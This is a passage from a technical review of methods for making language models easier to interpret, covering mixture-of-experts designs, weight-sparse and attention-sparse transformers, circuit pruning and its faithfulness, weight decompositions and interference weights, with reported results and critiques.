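With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases performed slightly worse than the others, and with more than 512 they performed better. But wider layers need more compute, and when Jermyn and colleagues tried to save compute by removing connections at random, the loss rose substantially. Monosemantic neurons became scarce when features were common, and almost none remained once a typical input contained about 128 features.

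Even the cleanest networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to most features, and these adjusted the network's confidence in its answers. The training method removed most superposition from the neurons, but not from their input vectors, which still held 512 features in 64 dimensions. These vectors correspond to a transformer's residual stream.

The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the wider evidence as unsettled. It cites one group that improved performance by reducing monosemanticity and another that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and model capacity. These findings can both be true, because we can't infer from a correlation what happens when a training penalty increases monosemanticity.

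### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models get wide layers with less computation. Each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If wⱼ is the router's weight on expert j and fⱼ(x) is that expert's output, the layer's output is Σ wⱼfⱼ(x), with most of the weights zero. This is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off. The layer computes only the chosen experts, but all of them take up memory.

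In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built MoE-X, a model of this kind with eight experts per layer, two of them active at a time. It uses ReLU so that most neurons inside a chosen expert are zero, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. They trained it and several other models on records of chess games, because the neurons can be compared with known facts about the board. In the table below, coverage is how well the best single neuron detects each fact, averaged over facts, and reconstruction is how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

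| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 style) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (horizontal version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly equal, but the legibility scores differ widely. Most of MoE-X's lead over the standard mixture comes from ReLU, which alone raised the reconstruction score to 0.829.

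On ordinary English text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, against 22.8 for GPT-2 Small. This comparison favors MoE-X because it used 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 used 124 million. A standard mixture of the same size as MoE-X did better than both, at 18.4. At the medium size, MoE-X did better than the standard mixture, at 14.8 against 15.4, so the constraint seems to worsen perplexity little or not at all here.

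Yang and colleagues also had a language model describe 1,000 neurons and then predict from each description which passages would activate the neuron. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder fitted to GPT-2, and the medium one beat it. The passages covered all levels of activation, so this test does not have the main weakness of the SoLU test.

Monet, which scored poorly on chess, has far more experts, with 262,144 in each layer (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025, *MONET*). To save memory, it splits experts into two halves, stores 512 versions of each, and pairs every first half with every second half. Its training loss has two added terms. One encourages the router to use all experts equally. The other, the ambiguity loss, is the average of 1 − max(g), where g is the list of routing weights for a token. It is smallest when the router puts all its weight on one choice.

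Park and colleagues compared Monet with slightly smaller dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet averaged 45.3% at 850 million parameters, 47.8% at 1.4 billion and 51.1% at 4.1 billion. The corresponding dense models averaged 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size was 1.7 points.

The evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic is weaker. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds" because it responds to the letters in formulas such as HClO, but it also responds to the F in "Formula F2", which doesn't look like a chemical symbol. Yang and colleagues suspect that the experts can't work independently because they share halves. However, Yang and colleagues' chess test scored individual neurons, while Park and colleagues' claims are about whole experts.

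Some of the benefit may come without any special design. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router activates a smaller share of the experts. Developers already choose these models for efficiency, so they give up nothing extra for this improvement in legibility.

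### Giving each expert its own output

Even when individual neurons are easy to interpret, their combined output can be hard to interpret, because all the chosen experts add their outputs to the same vector. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) avoid this summing by giving each expert its own entry in the layer's output. Each layer of their model, MoWE, has 768 tiny experts for a 768-entry vector, and the router picks 38 per token. Each chosen expert receives the whole input but outputs a single number.

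They trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of science and code. To score legibility, a language model described each output entry from the 20 passages that activated it most and then rated the description on the next 20. If r is that rating and q is the rating that a description of some other entry gets on the same passages, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

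| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5M | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| MoWE | 274.2M | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7M | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

The rotation replaces the entries with arbitrary directions in the same space. Only MoWE's score fell much after the rotation, so only its entries are more readable than arbitrary directions. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the dense model's outputs scored 0.489, slightly less than MoWE's entries did.

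Whether this legibility hurts performance depends on which model MoWE is compared with. MoWE beats the dense model at almost the same compute per token, though it stores 2.6 times as many parameters. But its loss is 0.2 nats higher than the standard mixture's, which is about 22% higher perplexity. Part of that gap may arise because the standard mixture has more parameters and uses 3% more compute. Training length also matters, since MoWE trailed the dense model until about 5.5 billion tokens.

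MoWE separates experts only within one layer, and attention and later layers can mix the entries again. When the model completed "A right angle is 90" with "degrees", Mankash and colleagues traced a path through four entries with labels such as "measurement numbers". Setting all four to zero lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670, so the model must have had other routes to the answer. Like the SoLU test, the specificity score depends on strong activations, and it comes from one trained model of each kind.

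### Meanings carried by combinations

Complexity can also move into combinations of units. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes building language models from very small experts, each with one meaning. A commenter objected that if training rewards only good predictions, one unit alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Limiting the number of active units doesn't prevent this if two can still be active at once. The post's author, whose models activate up to 12 experts per layer, suggested checking whether pairs of experts fire together more often than chance predicts. But dogs and leashes also appear together more often than chance predicts, so the check would also flag some experts that have only one meaning.

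*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) found a related effect in a toy model of sparse autoencoders. When concepts tend to occur together, an autoencoder can reduce its error at a given sparsity by becoming more polysemantic. A good measure of polysemanticity should therefore show this trade-off, but most of the widely used measures the paper tested did not show it reliably. If the same holds for language models, a legibility score that improves without any loss in performance may just be a poor measure of polysemanticity.

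Training a new model may also be unnecessary for getting cleaner units. *DUNE* (2026) splits the polysemantic neurons of a trained network while preserving its predictions, although in language models its monosemanticity results are strongest when the test counts only high activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP neurons of ordinary models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They traced circuits directly through these neurons, so their findings apply to the original model rather than a constrained one. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read if each neuron has several meanings.

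## Training with most weights set to zero

Neurons with a single meaning can still be densely connected, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the connections instead. In November 2025 they presented transformers in which almost all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

### How the training works

The models follow GPT-2's design and learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, or channels. The optimizer adjusts every weight as usual, but after each step the training program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

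The number of nonzero weights, called the L0, shrinks steadily over the first half of training, because models learn better when they start dense and become sparse gradually. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Sparser models also need larger learning steps, so Gao and colleagues multiply the usual learning rate by 1/√L0.

The training method also constrains the activations, though less severely, keeping only the largest quarter nonzero at many points in the network. The model also gets one dense component, a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store these patterns. The table has about four million entries, but they all have the same simple meaning.

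### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in such a circuit is one neuron, one residual channel, or one entry of an attention head's query, key or value. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

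To find the circuit, they attach a trainable number to every node and leave the model's weights alone. A node with a positive number stays in the circuit. The program fixes every other node at its mean activation over ordinary training text, one of several possible ablations. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimize

task loss + c × k

where k is the number of nodes kept and c sets the price of each. The in-or-out decision is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Finally, it adjusts k until the circuit just reaches a target loss.

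The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with equal pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also tried removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model in place, and the model's performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how it works:

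1. When the string opens, one residual channel records single quotation marks and another records double ones.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other distinguishes the two kinds.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the "any quotation mark" signal as its key and the "which kind" signal as its value. It therefore skips the words in between, finds the opening mark and copies its type forward.
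4. The output layer turns the copied value into a preference for the matching mark.

The head's query seems to be nearly constant, so the head attends to quotation marks whatever the current token is. To check this, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all kinds of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, less than a fifth of the rise from removing the head's output.

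Other circuits are messier. The one that counts brackets has six main channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the published explanation leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 edges.

### What the constraint costs

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves this trade-off, so developers can offset some of the lost capability. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

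Much of this comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. When the nonzero weights lie in irregular places, the fast units spend most of their time multiplying by zero. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, because even purpose-built chips would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

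How much easier a model becomes to understand also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues tried restricting each node's activation to two values, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but were generally harmed more by this restriction. The exact size of an activation seems to carry more of the information in those models, so an explanation has to account for it.

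### Circuits the full model does not use

A small circuit that does the task may not be what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the pruning. Much of the original result replicated. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, which is a useful check on the earlier figure because sparse models have fewer edges per node.

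But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori looked for a circuit that predicts "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, in sentences where the natural next word is "she" or "he". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical circuit was harder to find, but pruning could evidently assemble a behaviour from parts that the model uses for other things.

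Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", where the right answer is "him". Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences. Someone who had read such a circuit would have wrongly predicted that the full model would fail on them too.

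Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed once the rest of the network was removed, and a circuit that didn't use an attention pattern the full model relied on. Some of this may be because Drori changed the procedure, setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their means. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using means would have been more faithful. With means, the pronoun circuit had around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. These are problems with the pruning, so they don't settle whether sparse training makes the full model easier to understand.

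### A failure predicted from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit let Gao and colleagues test an explanation on the full model. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. In their reading, an attention head averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole context and writes the result to one residual channel. Later layers use a high value in that channel as a sign of nesting.

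An average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of opening brackets stays the same. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, which is less than the 0.05 that a flat list's single bracket gives over 20 tokens. If the circuit works this way, the model should close long nested lists with too few brackets. The full sparse model did this, and its errors tracked the value of the channel. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with too many brackets by putting brackets in a code comment before the list.

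Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This is better evidence than agreement on ordinary text, because the mistakes were predicted from a proposed mechanism, on inputs chosen to break that mechanism. So studying a constrained model can reveal a weakness in an unconstrained one.

The dense models' failure on long lists doesn't show that they compute an average. They might fail because such lists were rare in training, or because their attention to the early brackets weakens with distance for some other reason. To establish a shared mechanism, researchers would have to find the averaged signal inside a dense model and show that changing it changes the number of brackets the model outputs.

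Another result from Gao and colleagues has a similar limit. The same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the correlation is about as high as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are harder to predict whatever method a model uses, so the correlation doesn't show that sparse and dense models use the same method.

### Bridges to a dense model

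Gao and colleagues also tried to tie a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two residual streams before and after every attention block and MLP. At position i, write hᵢ for the dense model's residual stream and sᵢ for the sparse model's. The bridge has an encoder fᵢ from dense to sparse and a decoder gᵢ from sparse to dense. One part of the training loss penalizes errors in translation:

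Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), hᵢ)]

NMSE is the mean squared error, rescaled so that large activations don't dominate. Two more loss terms test whether each model can continue the other's computation. In the first, the dense model runs up to position i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. In the second, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both terms measure the KL divergence from the dense model's normal output. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary loss for predicting text.

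With L blocks there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, and training on all of them would take too much compute. These terms cover only the mixtures that switch between the models once.

The researchers tested the bridges by using them to steer the dense model. They picked a channel in the sparse model that appeared to represent the type of quotation mark, and gave the models a string opened with a double mark. They took the change in that channel that would make the opening mark look like a single one, translated it through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines like "while True", which end in a colon, from lines like "return True", which don't. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return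 True", but the effect was weaker.

This kind of steering shows that a direction in the dense model carries the relevant information and that later layers use it. The dense model might still compute or use that information through different steps than the sparse model does. Bridges make a shared mechanism more likely than matching outputs alone would, for the reason Olah gives about sorting programs whose memory must agree after every step. But the translation is imperfect, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. They call the work preliminary and suggest saving compute by building bridged models for narrow kinds of text, such as text involving deception.

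### Describing single weights

If sparse training makes the whole network clearer, researchers should be able to explain its weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on Gao and colleagues' Python model and Drori's story models. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. A function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

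A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and no others. The researchers therefore removed the weight everywhere except where the function f was true, and computed

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

CE₀ is the normal loss, CE_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and CE_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. The inverse is the recovery when the weight is restored only where f is false. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and f was true on no more than half of the tokens. For the "import" or "from" weight, recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%.

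The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. To count in the last column, a weight's average score over ten new samples of text had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

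Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarize this as 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models, which falls between their single-sample and ten-sample results. The cleanest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training text. In that comparison, sparsity raised the strictest score from 1.5% to 9.6%. The percentages are less certain, since changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted them by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

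Single weights can also be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate descriptions, several for numbers with one, two or three digits. These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They refer almost entirely to the current token and its immediate neighbours, so they miss anything that depends on a longer stretch of text. Nobody has checked whether they hold on text unlike the training data.

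### Making an existing model sparse

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute and produces a different model, so researchers have also tried making existing networks sparse. Simply deleting weights doesn't seem to help much. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of an image classifier and retrained it to recover its accuracy. The circuits for individual classes then had about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer weights, and they contained slightly more nodes than before. This differs from what Drori found in language models trained to be sparse, perhaps because those models were far sparser and could adapt their computation to the constraint as they learned.

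Deleting weights can also change a mechanism in ways that ordinary scores don't show. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in the circuit for choosing between two names remained, but the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy on the task fell to 17.7%. Yet this model had a better (lower) perplexity than one that had lost attention heads at random (74.6 against 140.1).

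Sparse weight decomposition rewrites the weights instead of deleting them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices A and B that are mostly zeros. Each column of A reads from a few inputs and produces one number, and the matching row of B writes that number to a few outputs. With h for an input to the matrix, the method minimizes

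E‖hW − hAB‖² subject to at most K nonzero entries in A and B

The error is measured on real activations, so the approximation is best in the directions the model uses most. A variant that needs no data matches W itself more closely but preserves the model's behaviour less well under heavy sparsity.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters. At equal loss, their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits built from transcoders. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, keeping about a third as many nonzero weights, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90 nats. Retraining the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, but needed 2.9 billion tokens.

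This is a large reduction, but the retraining rewarded predicting text rather than matching GPT-2, so the resulting model may no longer work the way GPT-2 does. Without the retraining, the model is more closely tied to GPT-2, but the approximation is worse.

### Splitting weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use parameter decomposition to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a remainder that captures what they miss, so the total equals the original exactly. Each part reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The parts can be dense, but the decomposition is sparse because the model needs only a few of them for any one token.

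Bushnaq and colleagues consider a part unnecessary for a token only if they can remove it in any combination with other unnecessary parts without changing the output. This test is stricter than removing all the unnecessary parts at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the score. Pruning can remove both parts, which makes the circuit look smaller than it is. They therefore train their decomposition against an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

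Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 working parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. With all the parts active but no remainder, the loss was 2.72 nats, against 2.71 for the original. When they removed the unnecessary parts, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for counting a part as necessary. The original model had reached losses in that range after only 8 to 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood a weak adversary much better than a strong one, with a KL divergence of 0.8 nats after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, since a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise, but they don't claim to know how much resistance is enough.

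The method has not yet worked well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They gave a language model four examples that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20% of the time, which is chance. It was right 62% of the time for parts found with their own method, which ties each part to a feature in the activations.

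### Interference weights

All these methods assume that a dense network contains a sparser one that accounts for its useful behavior. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this assumption at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model in terms of units that people can understand, which were tokens, positions and the features of a transcoder fitted to the MLP. They then computed 331 million "virtual weights", each of which is the direct effect of one unit on another.

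The virtual weights outnumber the parameters because they are products of the model's matrices. The model has 4,096 tokens, and the direct effect of an input token on an output token is the dot product of two vectors of length 256, the width of the residual stream. There are almost 17 million pairs of input and output tokens, but their vectors contain only about 2 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set each effect independently, and setting the useful ones correctly gives many others values that serve no purpose, which are called interference weights.

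For example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the model's predictions worse, but it has very little effect because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it. A researcher who looked for the largest weights would mistake it for an important connection.

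Turner and colleagues therefore rank weights by their effect on the output. If a weight w adds to the score of a token with probability p, and s is the activation of the unit it comes from, its effectiveness is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

When "IN" is present, p is close to zero for "utions", so the weight has almost no effectiveness despite its size. Deleting the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07.

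Most of the expanded model is therefore unnecessary, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues cut the virtual weights to roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance became much worse.

Better ranking would probably not solve this. The researchers also measured helpfulness, the rise in loss when one weight is removed, on a random sample. About 48% of the weights were helpful on average, though most only slightly. The most helpful 2.4% of all weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% accounted for 99%. A rough account of the model could leave out most of the weights, but a nearly complete one would have to include tens of millions.

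Turner and colleagues suspect that so many useful weights remain because tokens are the wrong units for describing what the model has learned. Suppose it has learned that any of 1,000 word endings can come before any of 1,000 word beginnings. This rule takes a million weights when written token by token, but only 2,000 with one intermediate unit for "a word has just ended". Deleting weights can't turn the long description into the short one, because each of the million weights helps slightly. Researchers would first have to find the intermediate units.

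## Restricting attention

A transformer with sparse weights can still have dense attention, because it computes attention weights separately for each input, and softmax gives every available token a weight above zero. An attention edge links a token to one it attends to in a given head. In a short paragraph of 64 tokens, each head has 2,080 possible edges, since a token can attend to itself and to every token before it. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so the paragraph has about 300,000 possible edges in total.

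Researchers can produce a constrained model by training the model to use fewer edges. They can also leave the model unchanged and produce a surrogate by holding its attention weights fixed while they explain everything else.

### A gate on every edge

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tune finished language models until most edges close completely. Penalizing the softmax weights would not do this, because a weight of 0.001 still lets some information through. They instead give each edge a gate that is either 0 or 1. With qᵢ for the query of token i and kⱼ for the key of token j, the gate is a random draw:

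Aᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(σ(qᵢ·kⱼ))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If qᵢ·kⱼ is −6, the gate opens about once in 400 draws, and if it is +6, the gate almost always opens. The attention layer then computes

SparseAttn(Q, K, V) = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gates need no new parameters, so fine-tuning can start from the original model's weights. They act after the softmax, so the remaining attention weights aren't scaled up to make up for the ones removed, and a head with every gate closed contributes nothing. Training needs a smooth approximation of the 0-or-1 choice, as it does when pruning weight-sparse models, and uses the Gumbel-softmax trick for this.

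The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which for one layer is

E|A| = Σᵢⱼ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

Draye and colleagues don't choose a rate of exchange between sparsity and accuracy. They put a cap τ on the cross-entropy loss CE and, with l numbering the layers, solve

minimize Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

This is the reverse of Bertsimas and colleagues' problem, which capped complexity and minimized error. To enforce the cap, the training program uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, with θ for the model's weights:

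max over λ > 0, min over θ, of Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ(CE − τ)

During training, λ grows while the loss is above τ, which gives more weight to predicting text, and shrinks while the loss is below τ, which gives more weight to closing gates. Training therefore removes edges until the loss has risen by the allowed amount.

The training loss can also include a distillation term, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the sparse model's. Draye and colleagues found that this term made training more stable and helped keep the model's behaviour unchanged. Because the term compares only outputs, it does not directly train the sparse model to keep the original's internal steps.

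A simpler restriction is top-k attention, in which each token attends only to the k keys with the highest scores. It is mainly used to save computation. Draye and colleagues argue that it is a poor way to make already trained models easier to understand, because imposing it after training breaks their performance. A small k removes edges the model needs, and a larger k leaves patterns too dense to read. Top-k attention also gives every token the same number of edges. In Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2, most tokens attend to nothing in a given head, so even k = 1 would keep too many edges. Researchers have tried this setting, called one-hot attention, to simplify models that match brackets.

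### How few edges are enough

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training passages (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 nats of their targets. The targets correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%, so the models lost a little capability. The sparse OLMo largely kept the original's scores on a subset of the benchmarks that OLMo's developers had used. Fine-tuning took about two weeks, on one H100 chip for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo, which is much less compute than training a weight-sparse model from scratch requires.

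The percentages depend on the length of the passage. If they are percentages of only the edges a token could have, GPT-2 keeps about five edges per head in a 64-token passage, and OLMo keeps about 580 per head in a 512-token passage, or slightly more than one per token.

Because the cap applies to average loss, it permits large changes in rare behaviour. If the sparse model's loss were 10 nats higher on a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the average loss would rise by only 0.001 nats, a twentieth of the increase allowed for GPT-2. Losses on passages this short also provide little evidence about edges that span thousands of tokens.

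### Smaller circuits

To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts, the second altered so that the right answer changes. They replaced each component's activation, one at a time, with its value from the altered prompt and ranked the components by the effect on the answer. They then ablated all but the top-ranked components and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

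In one task, GPT-2 is given a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, which it has to supply. The original model needed 61 attention heads for this, and the sparse model needed nine. The nine also looked more like textbook induction heads, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Other tasks included choosing the right name in a sentence about two people, giving a year later than one already mentioned, and filling in an argument's name in documentation. In these other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

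Some of these choices favour small circuits. For each model, Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, although the two methods can test different claims. They also ranked components separately for each sentence. When they used one ranking for a whole task, the results were mostly similar, but on the task about years the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different instances of the task. If so, each explanation is short, but a reader needs several to understand the behaviour.

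### Whether the old algorithm survives

Draye and colleagues show that a model can do without most of its attention edges after retraining, and they take this to suggest that much of a transformer's attention is redundant. But GPT-2 could have moved work from closing edges to open ones, or to other parts of the network, over its 1.2 million training steps. If the edges had been idle from the start, researchers could have cut them without retraining. Top-k attention fails on finished models, which suggests that the original model was using many of the edges it later lost.

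In a toy example, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one in the ordinary way and one with the penalty on edges. Both get the sums right. In the sparse model's first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits that must be added, and in the second layer it attends to the carry only when there is one. In the ordinary model, attention spreads over almost all the tokens, and no such procedure is visible.

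Someone who studied only the sparse model might conclude that transformers add the way schoolchildren do. The ordinary model may also do this, with a lot of useless attention on top, or it may instead combine rough estimates. The attention patterns don't show which. The two models in this example were trained separately from scratch, whereas the sparse GPT-2 started as the original GPT-2 and could have kept more of its methods.

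The sizes of the language models' circuits don't show how much of the original circuits survived fine-tuning. The nine heads that copy letters in the sparse GPT-2 could all be among the 61 in the original model's circuit, or fine-tuning could have shifted the copying to heads that previously did something else. Even a head that is in both circuits could attend to different tokens in each.

Evidence of continuity would have to come from interventions on both models. Barez and colleagues propose interchange interventions for testing surrogates in general. In the addition task, researchers could run the sparse model on 38 + 47, where adding the units digits produces a carry, and replace the activation that seems to hold the carry with its value from 31 + 42, where there is no carry. If the explanation is right, the answer changes from 85 to 75. If replacing an activation in the ordinary model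 in the same way causes the same change, and this also works for other sums, the two models share at least that step.

Fine-tuned models make such tests easier, because every head in the sparse GPT-2 has a counterpart in the original. Researchers could cut the same edge in both models and compare the effects, or start a computation in one model and finish it in the other, as Gao and colleagues did with their bridges. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because other heads in the original might compensate for the cut edge.

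### Freezing attention

The other way to simplify attention leaves the model's weights alone. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at token j, aᵢⱼ for the weight with which token i attends to it, and M for the matrix that a head applies to whatever it moves. The head adds this to token i's stream:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

The weights aᵢⱼ depend on the residual stream through queries, keys and a softmax, so the whole expression is not linear in x. If researchers record the weights on one prompt and treat them as constants, the expression becomes linear, so doubling a feature doubles its effect and the effects of different features add up.

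In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic freeze the model's attention patterns to build attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. With some corrections for errors elsewhere, the frozen version reproduces the model's output exactly, but only on that prompt. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

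Sometimes the graph omits the part that matters. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier token "Sally", which in effect explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It leaves out why the model attended to that token, presumably because "Aunt" came before it and has just appeared again. Researchers had already worked out this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a kind of regression.

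They found the same gap when they asked the model what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list and to a feature for tokens that follow that letter. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step works by directing attention. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

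The frozen version can also mispredict the effects of edits. If someone changed the first "Aunt" to "Uncle", the fixed attention weights would still copy "Sally" as strongly, while the real heads could attend elsewhere.

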